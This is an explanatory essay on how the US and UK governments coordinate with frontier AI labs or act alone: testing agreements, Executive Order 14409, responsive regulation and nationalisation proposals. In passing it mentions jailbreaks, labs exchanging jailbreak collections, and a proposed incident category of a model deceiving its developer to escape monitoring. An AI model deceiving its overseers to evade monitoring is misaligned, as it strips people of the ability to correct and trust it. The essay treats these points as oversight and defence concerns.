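# Coordination between governments and frontier AI labs, compared with government acting alone

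## What governments and AI labs can each do, and what coordination means

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments want to keep these companies' models from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into a power grid or make a chemical weapon. They have broadly three ways to do this. They can coordinate with the labs, which means agreeing with them to share information, test models, time releases or follow a common safety practice. They can act unilaterally, by restricting, compelling or taking over a lab's work without its agreement. A legislature can also pass a law that binds every developer within its scope.

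The choice between coordinating with AI labs and acting alone became pressing for governments in 2026, largely because of hacking. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, told a House subcommittee that June that frontier models could now find previously unknown software flaws by themselves (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He argued that this should have surprised nobody, since the ability had been improving for nearly two years, but policymakers had mostly not noticed.

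### What each side has

A lab has the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves), the engineers who trained it and the computers to run it. While the weights stay private, only the lab can retrain the model or add a classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks those flagged as dangerous. A lab also has records of what its customers do, and misuse often shows up there first. Citing threat reports published by Google and Anthropic, Meserole reported that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced models at every stage of a computer break-in, from scouting a target to stealing its data.

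Governments know things that labs do not. Their intelligence agencies track what hostile states intend, their weapons scientists know which missing piece of knowledge holds a would-be poisoner back, and their cyber agencies know which networks are fragile. Much of this is secret, so a lab's staff cannot write complete tests for these dangers on their own. Governments can also use the law to demand documents, refuse licences and prosecute. They have a public mandate too, which a company lacks when it decides that a risk to strangers is worth taking.

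A government can buy some of the technical expertise it lacks, and Britain has tried hardest to do so. Its AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, under research leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But the institute still depends on AI companies for access to models before release.

### The bodies involved

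The American testing centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, the commerce secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered that official documents call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

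CAISSI's job is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers that testers can demonstrate, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The same page says it also guards American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so one office both examines the companies and defends their interests abroad. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. It also has no statute of its own, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*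 (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government, it tests leading models before and after release, shares its findings with developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. It is a research organisation, not a regulator. UK AISI has stressed that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe.

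The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, is newer to this field than CAISSI but has far more influence. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the NSA and other national security bodies to work with industry to secure data centres and advanced models, and allowed for joint testing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By August, the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

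Meserole's Frontier Model Forum is the labs' own industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has a policy against lobbying, has put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and runs a private channel for members to warn one another.

### Three forms of coordination

A government can coordinate with labs through separate agreements with each one. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover pre-release testing and other research. In pre-release testing, a government body or other outsider examines a model before the developer makes it available. The developers may hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for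 AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes. This matters because a tester whose requests are all refused learns how well the model refuses, but little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. CAISI had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that it had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

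Developers can also brief government agencies without a signed agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes informal briefings, held when both sides agree to them, about a new capability or the early results of a developer's own attempts to break a model.

Labs can also work with one another. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The flaws include jailbreaks, which get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on a rival's, so a warning can alert the rival before someone uses it there. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier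 Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. But because the companies are competitors, competition law limits what they may arrange among themselves. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law let them share.

The broadest form of coordination is a single arrangement between the government and several labs. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and review by an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. The text also set no deadlines. In December each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the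 year and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but there is still no deadline for completing the audits.

These arrangements do not cover the same companies. The table compares the CAISI agreements of August 2024 and May 2026, the Forum's membership in June 2026 and the signatories of the September commitment.

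| Company | CAISI testing agreement | Frontier Model Forum | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (with Google DeepMind) | 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2026 | Yes | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies appear in every column. xAI does not receive warnings through the Forum, and no Chinese developer takes part in any of the three arrangements.

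### Acting without the lab's agreement, and making law

The American government has four main instruments for acting alone.

- Export controls: the Commerce Department can forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners without a licence, and the rules can treat disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.
- Emergency production powers: under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the president can make a company put orders for national defence ahead of its other work.
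- Procurement bans: agencies can stop buying a company's products and, in some cases, keep their contractors from using them on government work.
- Nationalisation: the state takes ownership or control of the company, which in the United States would very probably need an act of Congress, since in 1952 the Supreme Court undid President Truman's seizure of the steel mills for want of one.

The government can compel AI labs to act. In June 2026, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. This power also affects voluntary arrangements, because a company that knows officials could compel it may agree to things it would otherwise refuse. Taken far enough, this produces de facto licensing, in which companies do not release models without government permission even though no law requires it.

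Binding law applies without a company's consent, so it is not coordination. It also differs from an executive order to one company, because a legislature writes and publishes the rule in advance, and the rule applies to every developer who meets the definition. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. It presumes that general-purpose models above that threshold pose "systemic risk", and requires their developers to evaluate them, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though several bills would require testing before release.

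### Executive Order 14409

The main federal text on coordination is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 2, for example, directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with companies that choose to join, to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a scheme with the following parts.

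Officials develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. State and European laws set their thresholds by the computing power that went into a model, which a developer can work out for itself. Because this threshold is secret and depends on what the model can do, Latham & Watkins expect developers to have to ask the government whether their models count.

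Under the voluntary framework that accompanies the benchmark, a developer can ask for that determination while a model is still in development. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and it can choose those partners together with the government. A trusted partner is an organisation that receives a model before the public does, usually to strengthen its cyber defences. For example, a bank or an electricity company might use the model to find and fix its own weak points before attackers have the same tool.

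Latham & Watkins stress that the 30 days run before release to the partners, not before release to the public, a distinction much commentary has blurred. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order's wording. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, and section 3 provides no procedure to follow if the testers find something alarming.

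Section 3 of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section may be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials can draw from section 3, while section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws. Those laws include export control law, and the suspension of Anthropic's model came in the same month as the order. The order also gives companies no right that they could enforce in court.

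The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model would not become "covered" because it could guide someone through making a pathogen. The order does not mention CAISI, the body that had testing agreements with the labs, and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the danger. The White House declared the framework finished on 3 August without disclosing the document, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

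### Five tests for comparing arrangements

Debates about these arrangements tend to go unresolved because each side picks the measure on which its preferred arrangement does well. Asking the same five questions about every arrangement makes the comparison fairer.

1. Is the danger found? Someone needs both the model and the relevant threat knowledge, early enough to matter. The best evidence is a specific flaw or capability that testers found before an attacker did and that the lab had missed.
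2. How fast is it fixed? An order to withdraw a model can end the exposure within hours, but it repairs nothing, and the people who can repair the model work for the lab.
3. What does it cost legitimate users? A restriction on a model that is good at hacking also takes it away from the hospital technician looking for holes in the hospital's own network.
4. Does the good behaviour last? Companies change their minds under commercial pressure, and governments change hands. President Biden's main order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted until his successor's first day in office.
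5. Can the public hold anyone to account? Outsiders need to know who decided, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Without that they cannot detect regulatory capture, in which oversight comes to serve the companies overseen.

No arrangement is likely to do well on all five, and some of them inherently conflict. Secrecy is the clearest example. A company will show more to testers who keep what they see confidential, and it is harder to train a model to pass a classified benchmark, so secrecy probably helps testers find dangers. But it also means voters and legislators have to take the results on trust.

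## The case for governments and labs working together

People who want governments and AI labs to work together mostly start from the practical point that each side has something the other needs to keep a dangerous model from doing harm. Few of them would rely on goodwill alone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". But unlike advocates of unilateral action, supporters of coordination think regulators should normally work with the companies and rarely use force.

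*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) made an early version of this case. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They worried that a company that spends months on testing falls behind one that doesn't, so every company does less safety work than it would like. They proposed that companies cooperate on safety while still competing in research, and open more of their work to oversight. They did not offer this as a replacement for law. Drug companies also profit from being first to market, and Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason these companies don't skimp on safety is that regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive.

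The case as supporters make it today comes down to five arguments.

1. Visibility: a regulator can write a sensible rule only if it knows what a model can do, and the lab knows most about that. A lab under orders hands over what the order names, while a willing lab may also mention what nobody thought to ask about. So the regulator needs the lab's willing help.
2. Secrets: judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon takes classified knowledge of weapons and close access to the model. The government has the knowledge, the lab has the model, and neither can simply give its share away. So they have to test together.
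3. Speed: labs change their models within weeks, and legislatures take years to change a law. A rule written for today's models will soon demand the wrong tests. So the details should come from officials and engineers who talk to one another regularly.
4. Staff: testing a frontier model takes people who understand such models, and most of them work for labs. So a government that acts alone acts without the expertise it needs.
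5. Candour: a lab is usually the first to learn of a fault in its own model, and it can choose how much to say. Other labs watch what happens next. If officials punish the lab that speaks up, the rest will keep quiet. So officials should go easy on labs that report problems.

### What a lab will tell and what it will hide

Askell and colleagues argued that regulators who cannot tell how risky a system is will be either too strict or too lax. The gap in knowledge is also wider than it was for earlier technologies that worried governments. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, points out that the US government was directly involved in funding and developing those technologies, whereas private companies have built frontier AI largely out of its sight. OpenAI says, for example, that policymakers have little idea how far labs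 have got in using AI to speed up AI research. Much of that work goes on inside the companies, so officials could not assess it by inspecting a finished product.

The visibility argument is weak in claiming that a willing lab discloses more, because a willing lab also chooses what to leave out. CSET expects companies to withhold information about advanced capabilities for competitive reasons and to hesitate to report harm for fear of damaging their reputations. It suggests legislation where companies do not publish important information voluntarily.

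The best evidence for cooperation comes from outside AI. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on Braithwaite's years of interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Inspectors who acted as tough enforcers learned little, while friendly ones got tip-offs. A mine's safety director would take the inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. But in these cases employees were informing on their company, which was not itself volunteering anything. This supports letting inspectors talk to a lab's engineers, and protecting engineers who talk, at least as much as it supports good relations with the lab's management.

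The candour argument has a similar limit. It is a good reason not to punish a lab for reporting a problem, but not a reason to overlook what the lab did wrong, and a lab should always be worse off for hiding a problem than for admitting it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines the two ideas. It would give labs 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and labs that failed to report would face fines.

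### Secrets, speed and staff

Governments and labs already do the kind of joint testing that the secrets argument calls for. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CSET wants CAISI and the national laboratories to continue using classified data to test for chemical and biological ones. OpenAI concedes that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate". But the argument doesn't settle whether the lab has to consent. A government could order a lab to give it access to a model and then run secret tests on its own. It would still learn something, though probably less than with the lab's help, because the people who trained the model know best how to draw out its abilities.

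Supporters of cooperation tend to draw too much from the slowness of lawmaking, which is a reason to avoid detailed statutes but has little bearing on whether officials should ever compel labs to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Ayres and Braithwaite argued long before that inspectors have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed regulations. But a legislature can put a lasting duty into law, such as testing for certain dangers, and leave an agency to update the tests. Governments acting alone can also move very quickly when they order a lab to withdraw a model.

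CAISI is short of staff and runs on a small budget. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in May that the White House had realised it needed Anthropic, a company it had been fighting. OpenAI proposes letting CAISI hire quickly at competitive pay and bringing in experienced researchers for temporary tours of duty. Yet Britain has already shown that a government can hire such people, so a government that underfunds its testers and then cites their weakness as a reason to depend on the labs has caused that weakness itself.

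### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

This explains why a government might want a lab's goodwill, but not why a lab would keep offering it when a rival could gain by offering less. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is responsive regulation, which *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls arguably the most influential recent model of how regulators enforce rules.

A responsive regulator begins with persuasion, punishes the company if it cheats, and returns to persuasion if it starts complying again. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. Ayres and Braithwaite took the formal version from John Scholz, who had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by exploiting the other, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. The company exploits the regulator by evading the rules, and the regulator exploits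 the company by punishing it even when it complies. When they deal with each other repeatedly, a regulator playing tit-for-tat loses only one round to a company that always cheats and gets cooperation throughout from a company willing to comply, so the company does better by complying.

Braithwaite found in his fieldwork that many executives cared about obeying the law and about their reputations as well as profit, and that the same person could act from greed one month and from conscience the next. Treating such people as crooks from the start made them resentful and led them to look for loopholes, but a regulator who only used persuasion was easy to exploit. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, from his time at the US Office of Price Administration in the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the remaining 75% would probably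 obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. If something similar holds for AI labs, penalties would work mainly by encouraging compliance among companies that are never penalized.

The penalties need to come in steps. Ayres and Braithwaite pictured them as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common measures at the base. In their example, a regulator tries persuasion, then a warning letter, a civil fine, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the company's licence. A regulator that can only shut companies down can hardly ever do so, because for most offences a shutdown would be politically impossible and plainly unfair, and companies know this. Smaller penalties let the regulator respond to each refusal in proportion. Rising penalties also remove the incentive to prolong negotiations, which otherwise save a company money for as long as they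 last.

Ayres and Braithwaite also thought that the harshest penalty should be severe, so that regulators could "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group with enormous powers, including taking over banks and halting oil rigs, that they almost never used. The study could not measure whether those agencies achieved more than others, so it does not show that having severe powers and rarely using them works.

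On this theory, labs would soon become less cooperative if the government gave up its power to compel them. The Pentagon's Emil Michael seems to agree. He has vowed to bring in export controls if labs do not cooperate with the government, according to a headline that The Information ran above *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (2026). But the present American arrangement has too few intermediate penalties. It combines a voluntary framework that has no penalties with export controls and procurement bans that can cripple a business, and there is very little in between apart from fines under state law. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a threat to lose its credibility under these conditions.

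Frontier AI suits the theory in one respect. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-driven company that the regulator will meet only once, but a handful of labs deal with the same officials repeatedly. A regulator can tolerate being cheated once by a bad nursing home, but the stakes with frontier AI are higher. If a lab released a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, no later penalty would undo the harm. For dangers of that kind, a regulator has to check models before release, however well the lab has behaved so far.

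The theory also gives third parties a role in regulation, which AI policy has mostly ignored. Braithwaite argues that without them, "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". He and Ayres wanted citizens' groups to have a formal role, for example trade unions monitoring workplace safety. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, complained that later writers had largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglected such questions. CAISI's testing agreements have only two parties, the centre and the lab.

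### Building frontier models together

Some supporters of coordination want governments and labs to build the most advanced models together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners would pay for a giant cluster of computers and train frontier models on it under government security. His main precedent is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for a programme that the United States leads and its allies help to fund. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

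Belfield chose a partnership over nationalisation for practical reasons. Buying the companies at their market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. The government has also had little experience of running such large projects in recent decades. It would want the "active and willing partnership of US companies, not begrudging participation", and he thinks the surest way to get that is to let them profit.

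Belfield's strongest argument concerns the theft of model weights. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for them, and by Belfield's account no company met even the third in 2024. Resisting a determined hostile state requires one of the top two levels. Those could mean intrusive vetting of staff, sealed, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones, which would make hiring harder and slow research. A lab is unlikely to accept this unless its rivals do too, so the government would have to require it of all labs and help them comply.

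Belfield ranked the partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one. He put it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a hostile race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate. The partnership could also become less voluntary in its later stages. If it went well, it could absorb the remaining private projects, and chipmakers might for a time sell their best chips only to it. A lab that declined to join could then be unable to train a competitive model.

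### What the labs ask for, and what they gain

The obvious objection to this view is that it benefits the labs. Readers can check this against the labs' own proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in the same month, and the two proposals differ on the most important points.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | CAISI, before public release, once it has the staff | The lab, plus an independent evaluator that the lab engages; perhaps a government agency later |
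| Can the government stop a release? | No, CAISI only recommends changes | Yes, with legal limits on the power |
| What if the outside test is not finished? | If CAISI misses its deadline, the lab may release without penalty | The agency may fine the lab or bar it from releasing further models |
| Should federal law override state laws on the same risks? | Yes, once a federal framework is in place | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals |

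OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models. Labs would have to publish the findings, explain how they had responded, and undergo an independent audit every year. But the lab would still make the final decision on release, and it would benefit if CAISI were short of staff or computers. Overriding state law would also remove some of the few existing penalties.

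Anthropic asks for a government power that could hurt it, which makes its proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest. But one of the safeguards it suggests against government overreach would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's danger. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or a finding of catastrophic risk by the lab or its evaluator. A government with alarming classified evidence might then have to wait for the lab or an evaluator it had hired to agree. Anthropic recognises that labs may seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests assigning highly rated ones at random.

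The labs' public statements have since gone further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Closeness to government also brings the labs business and influence. Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth $200 million, which Amodei mentioned when describing how much the company and the Trump administration had in common. Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Strict rules can help large companies even when they cost them money, because small rivals may be unable to afford compliance, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns. Anthropic's version of such rules would favour large companies less than most, since it exempts developers that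 have AI revenue of $500 million or less and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Academic critics are harsher about arrangements that the labs run themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the labs' voluntary commitments "failing" on legitimacy because no democratic body had authorised them. It also held that no institution could compel a lab to withdraw a model, a claim the Commerce Department disproved two months later. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that companies that set their own standards cannot provide the independent authority that credible verification needs. This is a strong objection to pure self-regulation, but a weaker one to coordination with a government tester, provided the tester is independent in practice.

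The argument from secrets is almost unaffected if one ignores everything OpenAI and Anthropic say in their own favour and sets aside Askell and colleagues because of where they worked. It rests on who holds the classified knowledge and who holds the models, and neither fact depends on a lab's word. The visibility argument is weaker without these sources, but CSET's account and Braithwaite's fieldwork still support the view that officials should require a minimum of disclosure by law and then build relationships with the engineers, who will tell them more. The candour argument still supports leniency towards labs that report early, as long as concealment carries a heavier penalty.

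The other two arguments lose more force. The shortage of government staff can be shown without relying on the labs' word, but it is mainly a reason to hire people. Nobody disputes that models change quickly, and that supports flexible rules and frequent contact. None of the five arguments justifies letting the company being tested decide whether the results are good enough, although OpenAI's blueprint would leave that decision to the labs.

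## The case for government acting on its own authority

Supporters of unilateral government action think a company should never have the last word on whether to release a model that may be dangerous, a decision OpenAI's blueprint would leave to the labs. In their view, officials may still talk to the labs and learn from them, but must be able to act when talks fail or before any begin.

This view has two versions. In the first, the executive blocks or restricts a particular model whether or not its developer agrees, and the company otherwise carries on as before. In the second, the state takes control of frontier development by owning all or part of the labs or by directing their work. Blocking a model requires officials to recognise a danger and have the legal power to stop it, while taking control also requires them to run, or at least steer, some of the most difficult engineering in the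 world.

### Why a company should not have the last word

The most basic argument is that when something goes wrong, some of the cost falls on people outside the lab, which economists call an externality. Imagine a lab worth $1 trillion that expects to earn $20 billion from releasing a model, with a 1% chance that the model causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the lab cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion and its shareholders expect to come out ahead. These figures are invented, but the lab's expected loss is smaller than society's whenever a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Fines and lawsuits cannot fix this, because a bankrupt company stops paying, so someone has to step in before the release.

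In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman objects to companies having a say in how much risk the public should bear. By his account, a draft bill from Anthropic would have regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. He takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks smaller disasters are permissible. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make lesser harms lawful. He makes a stronger point by citing Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone can believe that and stay in the job because they think careful labs lower the risk, but the rest of the population faces the same risk and had no part in that judgement.

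A lab racing its rivals is also badly placed to judge its own release. Askell and colleagues feared that competition would reduce safety work, and concluded that companies should cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared this fear in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, but concluded that the government had to take charge. The argument is strongest for restrictions that apply to every lab. If officials block only one company's model, customers move to its competitors and the race continues.

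Another argument concerns who has the right to decide. Senator Bernie Sanders objects to a "handful of billionaires" deciding humanity's future with almost no democratic input. Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thought it absurd for a chief executive to command it. He argued that courts, constitutions and generals' habit of refusing illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at their first test.

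This is a good argument for public authority, but a weaker one for an executive acting alone. The restraints Aschenbrenner praised work only when officials are subject to them. If an official uses an emergency power to block a model, based on evidence nobody else can see, most of those restraints are missing. A legislature has at least as good a mandate as a president, and its decisions are public.

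Supporters also argue that negotiation wastes time in an emergency. Aschenbrenner imagined officials deciding whether to delay training by three months because of ambiguous signs that the next model might be unsafe, just as intelligence reports come in that China has stolen the current one. He thought ordinary regulation would be far too slow for such choices, and pointed to March 2020, when the United States shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. But governments that can issue a prohibition quickly once alarmed are much slower to build something, as his other example, the atomic bomb, shows. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

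The last argument is that a power loses credibility if the government never uses it. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to hold a severe penalty in reserve, but companies may discount a penalty they have never seen used. Events in 2026 lend this some support. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend a model in June, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* described reports that several AI executives now believed the government expected early access to advanced models and constant consultation about launches. Executive Order 14409 requires neither. Still, a penalty improves companies' behavior only if they can tell what provoked it.

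### Soft nationalisation

A government can gain control over what frontier AI labs build and release without buying or seizing them. This approach, soft nationalisation, leaves the companies in private hands and uses many separate levers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to describe six of these levers and the problems each causes.

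| Lever | What the government can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and data centres | Move a favoured lab up the queue, or seize facilities for it | New chips take months or years to arrive |
| Data, model weights and training methods | Make one lab hand them to another | The most valuable know-how is often unwritten |
| Money | Offer contracts, loan guarantees or protection from lawsuits | Cash is rarely the main constraint, and the strings attached slow the work |
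| Company boards | Trade a rescue for board seats, then replace the chief executive | Researchers can leave or stop trying |
| Staff | Speed up or hold back visas, or require security clearances | Officials can influence where people work but cannot command them |
| Regulation | Write energy, tariff or permit rules that favour cooperative labs | It can slow one lab down but does little to make another better |

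The Trump administration already uses similar measures elsewhere in the defence industry. It has told contractors to stop buying back shares and to limit chief executives' pay, and has made the government the largest shareholder in the chipmaker Intel and the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026).

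The Cairo Review expects control over AI labs to tighten in stages. First the government requires labs to report on their work, undergo evaluations and disclose large computing clusters. President Biden's 2023 order did some of this, using the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. Next the government sets conditions on training runs, releases and customers. After that, labs do classified work in secure facilities and the government gets priority in a crisis. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures fail, or after a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough or a training run that officials learn about too late. On this account, soft nationalisation was already under way in June 2026, but formal nationalisation was not close.

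The term is imprecise, however. The Cairo Review counts CAISI's voluntary testing as part of the first stage, which would make much ordinary coordination count as nationalisation. A better criterion is whether a lab could refuse and stay in business. A lab that is free to decline a test is coordinating with the government, but if it accepts because its chips, visas and contracts depend on the answer, the government is in effect acting unilaterally. This kind of control is also hard to hold to account, because different agencies use different powers under different laws, and nobody ever votes on those powers as a whole.

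### The Project that has not happened

Aschenbrenner's essay is the best-known forecast of government control. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Under "The Project", as he called it, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, since the labs might remain private companies working under defence contracts, like Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, though he spent much of the chapter arguing that nothing else would be safe.

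The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, soon took up the idea and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) then reported the results of a year's work on how to set up and secure such a project. It asserted that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

Aschenbrenner was right that demonstrations of hacking ability would help draw in the national security agencies, and roughly right about when. But the labs have not merged and the government project he predicted does not exist, although his deadline has not passed. He also expected models with freely downloadable weights to fade, leaving the American labs with secrets worth guarding. However, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) points out that the best open models were only three to six months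 behind the best private ones in mid-2026. That weakens the case for a Manhattan Project, since locking down the labs would keep the technology from others for only a few months.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, blames the nuclear comparison for misdirecting AI policy. The Cairo Review warns that the comparison could be self-fulfilling, because Chinese officials who hear Americans describe AI as a weapon will treat American labs as weapons makers and pull their own labs closer to the state.

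### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026, calls for state ownership of the labs came mostly from the left and were often as much about wealth as about safety. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued that the public should share in AI's proceeds because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. He proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, which it could use to block harmful decisions. He introduced the bill on 18 June, and his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presented it as a transfer of control from oligarchs to the people. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) added that executives who predict devastation for workers can hardly complain if the public takes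 a share. Ackerman would give the owners no compensation and use the Defense Production Act to force the transfer.

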